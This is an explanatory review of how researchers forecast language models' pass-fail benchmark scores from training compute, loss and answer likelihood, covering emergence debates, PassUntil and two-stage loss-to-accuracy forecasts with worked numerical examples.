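# Forecasting pass-fail task success from loss and answer-likelihood trends

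## Loss, answer likelihood and pass-fail scores

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. Developers train it to predict a huge body of writing and track its progress with the loss, which measures how badly it predicts. The loss falls smoothly as developers use more computation for training, but scores on particular tasks often do not improve steadily. A score on an arithmetic test, for example, can stay near zero through several sizes of model and then rise sharply in the next. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast task scores from smoother quantities, such as the loss or the probability that a model gives to a correct answer.

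Much of the interest in these forecasts comes from safety. AI companies and government institutes test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and want to predict when these capabilities will appear. But most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions on school subjects, common sense or programming. Any claim that the same methods work for dangerous capabilities is therefore largely an inference from harmless tasks.

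### From a sentence to a loss

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write text, the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and predicts again (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

Take the sentence "The moon orbits the Earth", and suppose that each word is one token. The probabilities below are invented.

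| Text so far | Next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The | moon | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The moon | orbits | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The moon orbits | the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| The moon orbits the | Earth | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the five, 0.000144, or about 1 in 7,000. For a long text this product becomes too small to handle, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and flip the sign so that better predictions give smaller numbers. The last column adds up to 8.85. Dividing by the five tokens gives 1.77, and that is the loss on this sentence. In general, for a text of T tokens,

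L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens).

The loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Some researchers use logarithms to base two and report bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss in nats. Here it is e^1.77, or about 5.9, so the model does as well on average as if it were choosing evenly among about six tokens at each step. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) gives the example of a loss of 2 nats, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4.

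Developers usually compute the loss on text held out of the training data, because a model can do well on its training text by memorising it. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), for example, used a held-out set of one billion tokens. Over that much text, whether the model knows a single fact, such as what the moon orbits, has almost no effect on the average loss.

To fill in the table, an evaluator uses teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the real sentence instead of letting it generate its own. Suppose that after "The moon" the model gives a probability of 0.30 to "shines" and only 0.10 to "orbits", the next token in the real sentence. If the model were generating text, it would more often continue with "shines". Under teacher forcing, the evaluator records the 0.10, adds "orbits" to the text, and goes on to the next token. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes how developers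 use the same procedure in training, where the model predicts each token from the true preceding text and not from its own earlier guesses.

Teacher forcing also gives the answer likelihood. If "The moon orbits" is the question and "the Earth" is the correct answer, only the last two rows count, and the answer likelihood is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, or −0.33 as a logarithm. This number is useful because it can be measured even when the model would almost never write the answer itself. An answer with a probability of one in ten million has a logarithm of −16.1, and an evaluator can track increases in that value from one model to the next.

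### How loss falls as training compute grows

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the approximation that most researchers still use. Running a model over one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens needs about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Loss then follows compute along a power law,

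L(C) = c/C^g + h,

where C is training compute, c and g are constants that researchers fit to the losses of models they have already trained, and h is a floor. The floor is there because some of the loss is nobody's fault. In the table, more than half of the total comes from "moon", and no reader, however learned, could have guessed that a sentence starting with "The" would be about the moon. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) introduced the terms irreducible loss for this floor and reducible loss for the part that shrinks with scale.

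Kaplan and colleagues fitted the law without a floor and found g of about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and corrected the earlier work on how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text: the two should grow in equal proportion. They also put a floor into the formula, with one term that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the text grows,

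L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor. When a developer splits the compute in the best way, this collapses into the simple law above. The fit then has a floor of 1.69 nats and an exponent of about 0.154, but that exponent applies only to the loss above the floor.

The choice between a law with a floor and one without matters mainly for long-range forecasts. From a starting loss of 2.5, ten times the compute gives a loss of 2.23 without a floor and 2.26 with one. Ten thousand times the compute gives 1.58 and 1.89, and 1.58 is below the floor that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated. The data do not firmly settle which law is right. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports fits to one set of training runs under different limits on the floor's height, and the exponent moved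 from 0.048 to 0.074. A curve with two power-law terms fitted those runs better than a curve with one, and its slower term, which governs the largest runs, had an exponent of only about 0.03.

Even so, OpenAI fitted this power law with a floor to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately shortly after the training run had started (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). OpenAI had trained the small models by the same method as GPT-4, and a forecaster without that control should expect larger errors. The law also covers only pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Companies now train their models further, to follow instructions and solve problems, and c/C^g + h has no term for that later training.

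### How a test turns output into a score

It is hard to tell from a loss of 1.89 nats whether a model can debug a program. Tests measure that ability, and most of them score each attempt as either a success or a failure.

Multiple-choice tests often score a model on the probabilities it gives the options, without having it write an answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The evaluator uses teacher forcing to get the probability of each option, rescales these probabilities to add up to one, and takes the highest as the model's choice. Suppose that for "What does the moon orbit?" a model gives 0.020 to "the Earth", 0.030 to "the Sun", 0.006 to "Mars" and 0.004 to "Venus". Rescaled, these are 33%, 50%, 10% and 7%, so the model's choice is "the Sun" and it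 scores zero. A slightly better model that gives "the Earth" 0.031, with the rest unchanged, scores one. If the probability of "the Sun" had also risen, to above 0.031, the score would have stayed at zero, so the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. Some evaluators instead put all the options in the prompt and ask for a letter, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. With either method, random guessing among four options scores 25% on average, so the scale effectively starts there instead of at zero.

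Exact match is harsher because the model must write its own answer and gets credit only if the text is identical to the correct one. A seven-digit sum with one wrong digit scores the same as gibberish. The model also builds on the tokens it has already written, so an early mistake can make the rest of the answer wrong.

Coding tests and practical tasks are scored by checking whether the model's work succeeds, rather than by comparing it with a fixed text. In HumanEval, the standard example, the model writes Python functions and the evaluator runs them to see whether they work. In longer tasks, the model uses a computer over many steps and the evaluator checks the end state. Answer likelihood is less closely tied to success on these tests, because thousands of different programs may solve one exercise and the chance of success is the sum of their probabilities. The probability of any single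 reference solution is only a lower bound on that sum, and for a long program it can be a tiny fraction of it.

### Emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the field its definition of emergence, which is that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As scale increases, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. Three-digit addition is an often-quoted example. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, repeat the figures: a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. They object to the word "emergence" because in the study of complex systems it refers to a new and simpler description of a system's behaviour and does not require a sudden jump. The narrower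 sense, a sharp rise from a score near zero or chance as models get larger, is enough for forecasting.

Wei and colleagues also describe a case in which a flat score looked like a limit of the model's design. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 operations, did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a differently built model of similar size. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general kind trained with about eight times the compute, later did the task well above chance, so more scale was enough to improve the score.

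Flat scores may partly hide improvement in small models. Wei and colleagues measured models' loss on the correct answers for six tasks with emergent scores, and found that the loss was already improving among the small models whose scores had not moved. Researchers dispute how far this makes emergence an artefact of scoring. Wei and colleagues drew a modest conclusion, since the improving loss did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would take off.

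### Why evaluators want a smooth signal

Two models can both fail a task when one is much closer to succeeding. Suppose the task has one correct answer, to which model A gives a probability of one in a thousand and model B one in ten million. If an evaluator lets each model try 100 times, B will almost certainly have no successes, and there is about a 90% chance that A will have none either. Suppose also that in earlier models every tenfold increase in compute multiplied the answer's probability by a hundred. If that continues, A will succeed once in ten tries after one more such increase, and B only after three. Someone deciding whether to put safeguards in place now needs to know this difference, which is clear from the answer log-likelihoods of −6.9 and −16.1 but not from two pass-fail scores of zero.

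Running the test more times helps only a little. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval from smaller models, but its researchers found that very low pass rates were "difficult or impossible to estimate". They used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of tries, and they excluded the 15 hardest problems. These choices were statistically sensible, but they meant that the method could not forecast performance on problems that small models never solved. A dangerous capability that no model has yet shown is that kind of problem.

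A forecast that runs from compute to success on such a task depends on four premises:

1. Training compute predicts loss.
2. Loss predicts answer likelihood on the task in question.
3. Answer likelihood predicts pass-fail success.
4. The signal comes early enough to use.

There is good evidence that compute predicts loss, at least while developers keep their training method fixed. The link from loss to answer likelihood is less certain, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and a dangerous task may depend on only a small part of it. Researchers can avoid this step by measuring answer likelihood directly in a series of small models and extrapolating from that. They cannot avoid the step from likelihood to success, which looks weakest for long tasks with many possible solutions. Even a trend that fits well may come too late to help, because once a few models have begun to succeed,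 an evaluator can simply count the successes.

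## How gradual gains in likelihood produce sudden gains in pass rate

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps in test scores come from how researchers score the answers. They assumed that the loss on each token of a correct answer falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too. But the chance of passing an exact-match test is roughly the product of the token probabilities, which stays near zero until each probability is high and then climbs quickly. A small test also tends to record a tiny pass rate as zero, which makes the early part of the curve look flat.

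### An answer of ten tokens

Suppose that a correct answer is ten tokens long and that a model has the same chance of getting each token right.

| Probability of each token | Loss per token (nats) | Average wrong tokens per answer | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

As the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22, the pass rate rises by 11 percentage points. As the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.05, a much smaller drop, the pass rate rises by 49 points. Someone who looked only at the pass rate might conclude that the larger models had suddenly learned the task.

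Schaeffer and colleagues write the loss per token as a power law in the number of parameters, N. For an answer of n tokens this gives

pass rate ≈ e^(−n × (c/N)^a),

where c and a are positive constants. The formula treats mistakes on different tokens as independent, which they are not in real models, but the curve it produces looks much like the published cases of emergence.

A longer answer multiplies the exponent by a constant, as a smaller model would, so it delays the rise without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. The steepness depends on a, which measures how fast the loss on this particular answer falls. In the three-digit sums that Krakauer and colleagues quote, accuracy went from 8% to 80% as the model grew from 13 to 175 billion parameters. For the formula to produce that, the total loss on the answer must fall from 2.5 nats to 0.22, a factor of 11. With the exponent that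 Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a similar increase in compute cuts the average loss above the floor by only about a third. The loss on sums must therefore have fallen far faster than the loss on text in general, so the smooth fall in average loss is not enough to explain the jump.

This is plausible, since a model may learn different skills at different times. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn discrete skills in order of how often the training text requires them. The average loss can then follow a smooth power law even though each skill arrives abruptly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looked for such abrupt gains by tracking the loss on individual examples during training. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by how their loss changed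 distinguished only the position of the digit being predicted. The researchers could identify the skill of carrying a digit when they also split each example's loss into parts, one for each of several directions in which training was changing the model's parameters. These results weaken Schaeffer and colleagues' premise, because the loss on one kind of answer may change abruptly even when the average loss falls smoothly.

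### Scoring the same answers in a different way

If the scoring causes the jump, a different score for the same answers should remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored by exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed near zero and then rose sharply with model size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly as model size increased.

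They also examined other researchers' claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. BIG-Bench has 39 preferred scoring methods, but a hand-made list of emergent abilities included cases under only four of them. More than 92% of the cases used either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which is a pass-fail score for the model's top choice. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because widely used scores would account for most claims whatever caused them. The figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two scores.

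A multiple-choice grade can jump without any multiplication. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which an underlying score changes smoothly but the test measures only how often it is above a pass mark. If most questions are about equally hard, a modest improvement carries many of them over the mark at around the same time, but if their difficulty varies widely, the test score rises gradually. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the options.

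Schaeffer et al. (2023) created jumps in pass rate on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted an image as a success only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a pass mark can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

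Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that a smoother score does not remove the sudden rise in exact match, which is often the measure people care about. Someone who needs a correct sum, for example, may not care that a wrong one is only a digit off. A nearly working cyberattack may do no harm while a working one may do a lot, so an evaluator of dangerous capabilities would still need to forecast the pass rate.

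### Measuring very low success rates

A test's resolution is the smallest difference in success rate it can detect. If a model makes N attempts and all of them fail, the evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3/N. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of zero from one attempt at each is compatible with an average success rate of up to about 1.8%. The first model in the table above passes 0.1% of the time, so an evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

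Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic test questions so they could measure lower accuracies. All four GPT-3 models then scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. So some of the zeros in the original results probably came from models with low but nonzero accuracy.

Hu and colleagues instead sample the model's answers to each question at random until r of them are correct, a method they call PassUntil. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after at most 100,000 attempts, or 10,000 on HumanEval. Easy questions need few attempts, so most of the computation goes to hard ones.

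The estimates are rough. If r is 1 and the true success rate is one in a thousand, the average of 1/K over many repetitions is about 0.7%, seven times too high, because a few early successes pull the average up. Lucky guesses are also a problem at such low rates. One of the tests asks for the name of a film described in emoji and accepts any output that contains the title. A small model could name a film called *It* by chance, without understanding the emoji, so Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 questions.

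With these measurements they could test a forecasting formula. They derive a version of the power-law formula above in which the answer length is part of the constant c. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

ln(−ln(pass rate)) = constant − a × ln N.

An evaluator can then fit the line to small models and extend it to a larger one. The jump in three-digit addition looks less surprising on this scale. A line through the scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion gives about 72% at 175 billion, where the actual score was 80%. If the 1% and 8% scores are rounded to the nearest percentage point, the forecast could be from about 60% to 83%. But this is one task, and it is easier to find a curve that fits when the answer is already known.

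Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on computer code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. Each series had seven models, ranging from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. The researchers fitted the formula to the six smaller models in each series and used it to forecast the pass rate of the largest.

They tried fitting a single line to the average pass rate on each test, and a separate line to each question. Separate lines help because questions improve at very different rates. The smallest model solved one HumanEval problem 0.4% of the time, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved it 80% of the time. On another problem, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed only 0.8% of the time. For problems with too few successes to fit a line, the researchers forecast the loss on a correct answer, then converted it to a pass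 rate using the relationship between loss and pass rate on easier problems.

| Test and training data | Actual pass rate | Forecast from one line | Forecast from separate lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

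The 0.05% error highlighted in the abstract is the best result in the table. With separate lines, the forecast for Emoji Movie was 19% too high. The predicted models were only 1.6 times as large as the largest model in the fit, with about 2.5 times its training compute. None passed more than 6% of the time, so the experiment did not test whether the line holds through the steep part of the curve.

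The straight line failed on a different group of tasks, in which a model must infer an unusual rule from a few examples, such as writing a date with exclamation marks between the numbers. On five of the eight tasks, improvement sped up as models got larger, so a line fitted to small models would have forecast too low a pass rate for larger ones, which is the dangerous direction for an early warning. The need to get several steps right in a row does not explain the speedup, because multiplying the steps' success rates makes improvement slow down on this scale. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task and that a faster-improving one eventually takes over, but they call their test of this idea superficial. They could fit curves to the results on these tasks but did not claim to predict them. PassUntil also does not work on multiple-choice tests,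 where guessing alone gives a success rate well above zero.

### Tasks on which continuous scores also stay flat

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps in performance that remained when they changed the scoring metric. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same training loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to rise. These four were two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and two sets of mathematical word problems.

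The researchers then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The average probability that a model gave to the correct option stayed flat above a loss of 2.2, just as accuracy did. Poor resolution cannot explain this, since an evaluator can measure that probability even when the model answers incorrectly.

The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement was not real progress on the task. On a four-option exam, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, even though it has learned no more about the questions. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as better than guessing, and their models did not reach such scores until the loss reached the threshold. They raise a similar objection to the LaMDA results,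 estimating that only the largest model beat guessing on the tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored. This estimate depends on their assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues normalised the scores. They also reject the probability of the correct option's text as a measure, because the probabilities of the wrong options may rise along with it.

Their objection is strongest for the two exams. They reported only exact-match scores for the word problems, so the multiplication argument could still explain the flat results there. The value of 2.2 also does not transfer to other models, because loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer.

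*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers another reason why scores can jump. Most studies train only one model of each size, but two models that differ only in their random starting values may learn different things. To imitate repeated training runs with less computation, Zhao and colleagues randomised the final layers of a model with 0.5 billion parameters and continued training it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times. When MMLU made up 10% of the training data, some of the models scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the right format, while others scored 25% or more. The models also fell into two groups by their loss on the MMLU answers, so the pass-fail scoring did not create the split. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around or above 25% on every run.

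On their account, the chance that a training run succeeds rises gradually with scale, even though an individual run either learns the skill or does not. A forecaster with one run at each size would be extrapolating from something close to a series of coin flips. The evidence comes from small models and partial retraining, and repeating the largest training runs 80 times to check would be too expensive. The evidence also suggests that part of the MMLU threshold may come from models learning to answer with a letter rather than from a sudden gain in knowledge.

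### Explaining a jump and predicting its date

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some published examples of emergence come from the choice of score and from tests with too few questions. They do not deny that emergence can happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, reaches a similar conclusion and notes that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores and inside the models.

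Even where the argument is right, it explains a jump only after it has happened. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored existing models and did not forecast the pass rate of a larger one. To predict when a model will start to succeed, an evaluator needs the values of c and a for that task, and has to estimate them from models that almost always fail. If the answer's probability is flat until the loss reaches some threshold, as on Du and colleagues' exams, the smaller models' results contain no trend to fit.

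Where there is a trend, small errors in its slope have large effects on the forecast date. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of completing a task, and an evaluator wants to know how much more compute it will take to reach one in ten. The total loss on the answer has to fall from 13.8 nats to 2.3, a factor of six. If the loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.3, that takes about 400 times as much compute. If the true exponent is −0.4, it takes about 90 times as much, and if it is −0.2, about 7,800 times.

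## Two-stage forecasts from compute to loss to accuracy

Loss is easier to extrapolate than accuracy. Many researchers therefore forecast a large model's loss first and then estimate how accurate a model with that loss will be. This two-stage forecast takes four steps:

1. Train a series of small models with the same design and training text as the planned large model.
2. Measure their losses and fit a curve from training compute to loss.
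3. Measure their accuracy on the task and fit a curve from loss to accuracy.
4. Read the large model's expected loss off the compute-to-loss curve, and put it into the loss-to-accuracy curve.

This method also needs few training runs to fit the loss-to-accuracy curve. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model partway through training, and each checkpoint provides a data point with its own loss and accuracy. Sixteen runs can supply more than a thousand points.

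The loss-to-accuracy curve is usually S-shaped. Models with a high loss can only guess, so their accuracy sits at chance level. As the loss falls, accuracy rises and then levels off near 100%. A common formula is

accuracy = b + (1 − b)/(1 + e^(k(L − m))),

where L is the loss, b is the chance level, m is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between chance and 100%, and k sets the steepness of the rise.

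*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this method assumes that average loss is enough to predict accuracy on every task, and that an S-shaped curve describes the relationship well. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases.

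### How a small error in the loss grows

An invented example shows how the two curves work together. Suppose that a forecaster has fitted these curves for a test with four options per question:

loss = 0.6 + 1.2/(C/10^20)^0.15

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(8(loss − 1)))

| Training compute (C) | Forecast loss (nats) | Forecast accuracy | Accuracy if the true loss is 0.05 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
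| 10^20 | 1.80 | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| 10^21 | 1.45 | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| 10^22 | 1.20 | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| 10^23 | 1.03 | 58.6% | 66.1% |
| 10^24 | 0.90 | 76.6% | 82.5% |

An error of 0.05 nats hardly matters near the floor, where the curve is almost flat. Around a loss of 1, where the curve is steepest, accuracy changes by about 1.5 percentage points for every 0.01 nats, so the same error shifts the forecast by about 7.5 points. The error also changes when the forecaster expects models to reach a given accuracy. Lowering the loss from 1.03 to 0.98 takes 2.3 times as much compute in this example, so a forecaster whose predicted loss is 0.05 nats too high would expect 66% accuracy at 2.3 × 10^23 operations when a model trained with 10^23 could already reach it.

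Another problem is that scores on the flat part of the curve barely depend on where its midpoint is. Suppose the forecaster has trained only the two smallest models, which score 25.1% and 27.0%. If the midpoint were at a loss of 0.9 instead of 1, they would score 25.1% and 25.9%. On a test of 1,000 questions, a difference of one point is within the noise, so the forecaster could not tell which curve was right. Yet at 10^23 operations, the curve with its midpoint at 1 gives 59% and the other gives 45%.

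An error of 0.05 nats in the loss is realistic for a long extrapolation. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further a forecast goes beyond the small models, and that the floor adds further uncertainty. In the example, an exponent of 0.17 instead of 0.15 would lower the loss at 10^23 operations by 0.055 nats.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how unstable these fits can be. They made several independent estimates of the compute-to-loss curve, each based on 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The estimates agreed for models of about that size but diverged for much larger ones, mainly because they gave very different values for the floor. Small models were also very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. With only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each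 size, the researchers could not see a scaling law at all, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Too little tuning can therefore spoil the loss forecast, which the accuracy forecast depends on.

### Which loss to use

Papers differ in which loss they use to link compute to accuracy. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) uses the loss on general web text to predict the average error rate over many tasks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) uses the likelihood of the correct answers on a single test. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also uses answer likelihood, but makes a separate forecast for each of eight tests.

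The extrapolation factor in the table is the compute of the predicted model divided by that of the largest small model in the fit.

| Study | Loss in the middle | Models in the fit | Predicted model | Extrapolation factor | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Loss on web text | 6 models, up to 1.4 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters | 24 | 0.05% to 2.9% of the true average error rate, depending on training text |
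| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Likelihood of correct answers on one test | Models using up to 10^22 operations, plus Llama 2 models for the loss-to-accuracy curve | 405 billion parameters | 3,800 | Slightly too low; no figure given |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Likelihood of correct answers on each test | 16 models, up to 1.3 billion parameters | 7 and 13 billion parameters | 80 and 200 | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average |

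#### Loss on general text

Gadre and colleagues link the loss on web text, L, to the average error rate with the formula

Err(L) = e₀ − k × exp(−gL),

where e₀, k and g are constants that they fit to the data. The formula for exact match is a special case, in which e₀ and k are both 1 and g is the answer's length in tokens. Gadre and colleagues let the data determine all three constants because they were averaging over tasks of many kinds.

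They also had to allow for the way companies now train models. Small models are cheaper to run, so companies often train them on more text than would be the most efficient use of the compute. Two models with the same compute can then have different losses. Gadre and colleagues therefore used the ratio of training tokens to parameters, M, as a second input:

L(C, M) = E + (a × M^h + b × M^(−h))/C^h.

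Changing M moves the curve up or down but leaves the exponent h the same. When fitted to five models with at most 411 million parameters, this formula predicted the loss of the 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.7%. That model used about 280 times the compute of the largest of the five.

Fitting the loss-to-accuracy curve required larger models. Gadre and colleagues added a sixth model, with 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the average error rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05% of its true value. Without the sixth model, the forecast was off by 10.6%. The 0.05% error was their best result, for models trained on the RedPajama dataset. The same method was off by 0.14% and 2.9% on two other training datasets.

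Forecasts for individual tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible way to continue a passage, the forecast error rate was off by 26%, 80% or 82%, depending on the training text. Errors on different tasks presumably cancelled out in the average. Gadre and colleagues had also kept only the 17 of 46 tasks on which a model with only 154 million parameters could score at least 10 points above chance. This avoids fitting curves to noise, but someone watching for a dangerous capability usually cares about one task, often one that small models fail.

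#### Likelihood of the correct answer

Meta's forecast covered one test, ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Meta's researchers trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations, and found the most efficient model size for each amount of compute. They then fitted a linear trend relating compute to the likelihood these models gave the correct answers.

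For the loss-to-accuracy curve, Meta added its previous generation of models, Llama 2. The largest of these had used about a fiftieth of the compute of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, so this curve needed much less extrapolation than the trend in likelihood. But Llama 2 had a different tokenizer and different training text, so Meta had to assume that the same likelihood would mean the same accuracy in both generations.

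Meta describes the forecast as "quite accurate" and says it "only slightly underestimates" the final score. This may have been an easy forecast. The model scored 96.9% on ARC Challenge after further training. If its score before that training was also close to 100%, it was on the flat top of the curve, where even a fairly large error in the likelihood has little effect on the predicted accuracy.

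Bhagia and colleagues provide a better test because they report the errors for eight tasks. They predicted the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models, whose developers publish the models and training details. They trained a fixed "ladder" of four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, instead of searching for the most efficient size at each compute budget. They trained each size on one, two, five and ten times the amount of text usually considered efficient for its size. The whole ladder used about 1% as much compute as the two target models.

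They defined the loss on a task as the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes, which makes the loss less dependent on the tokenizer. They fitted the compute-to-loss curve with model size and training tokens as separate inputs, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done for general text. They fitted the loss-to-accuracy curve to about 1,400 checkpoints.

The forecasts for HellaSwag, MMLU and two common-sense tests, PIQA and Social IQa, were within about two points of the true accuracy, but those for ARC Challenge were 10 and 11 points too low. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the ladder overestimated the loss on ARC Challenge by 7%. Given the true loss, the loss-to-accuracy curve still underestimated the accuracy by 7.6% of its value, and the two steps together underestimated it by 16.9%. Both errors made the model look weaker than it was, which is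 worse for an early warning than making it look stronger.

The steeper the loss-to-accuracy curve, the more an error in the forecast loss changes the forecast accuracy. At the midpoint of the curve that Bhagia and colleagues fitted for HellaSwag, a change of 0.05 bits per byte moves accuracy by about 11 points. For CommonsenseQA, another common-sense test, it moves accuracy by only about 2 points. This is why the CommonsenseQA accuracy forecast for the smaller target model was only 4% off, even though the loss forecast was 12% off. The HellaSwag accuracy forecast succeeded because the loss forecast was only 0.3% off.

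Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that accounts for the wrong options as well as the correct one. When they used the target model's true loss, it predicted accuracy slightly better overall. But its values span a narrow range. On PIQA, a drop from 0.69 to 0.65 nats corresponds to a rise from chance to 83% accuracy. When they forecast this loss from the ladder, the average error in accuracy was above 5 points for both target models.

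They then tried the loss on general web text, the kind of measure Gadre and colleagues had used. The average errors were about 2 and 3 points, smaller than with the task-specific loss. The web-text loss did worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have the most questions, but avoided the large misses on ARC Challenge. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend a task-specific loss in general, because the loss on web text may predict accuracy poorly for tasks on unusual subjects. They tested only two target models from one family, so their results do not settle which loss is better, but their reasoning is persuasive for dangerous capabilities.

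They found that the loss-to-accuracy step tended to have larger errors on tasks whose loss fluctuated more over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. The correlation was 0.82 for the smaller target model and 0.86 for the larger, though the comparison covered only ten tasks. This could help a forecaster decide which forecasts to trust, because the fluctuations can be measured without any information from the target model.

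### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

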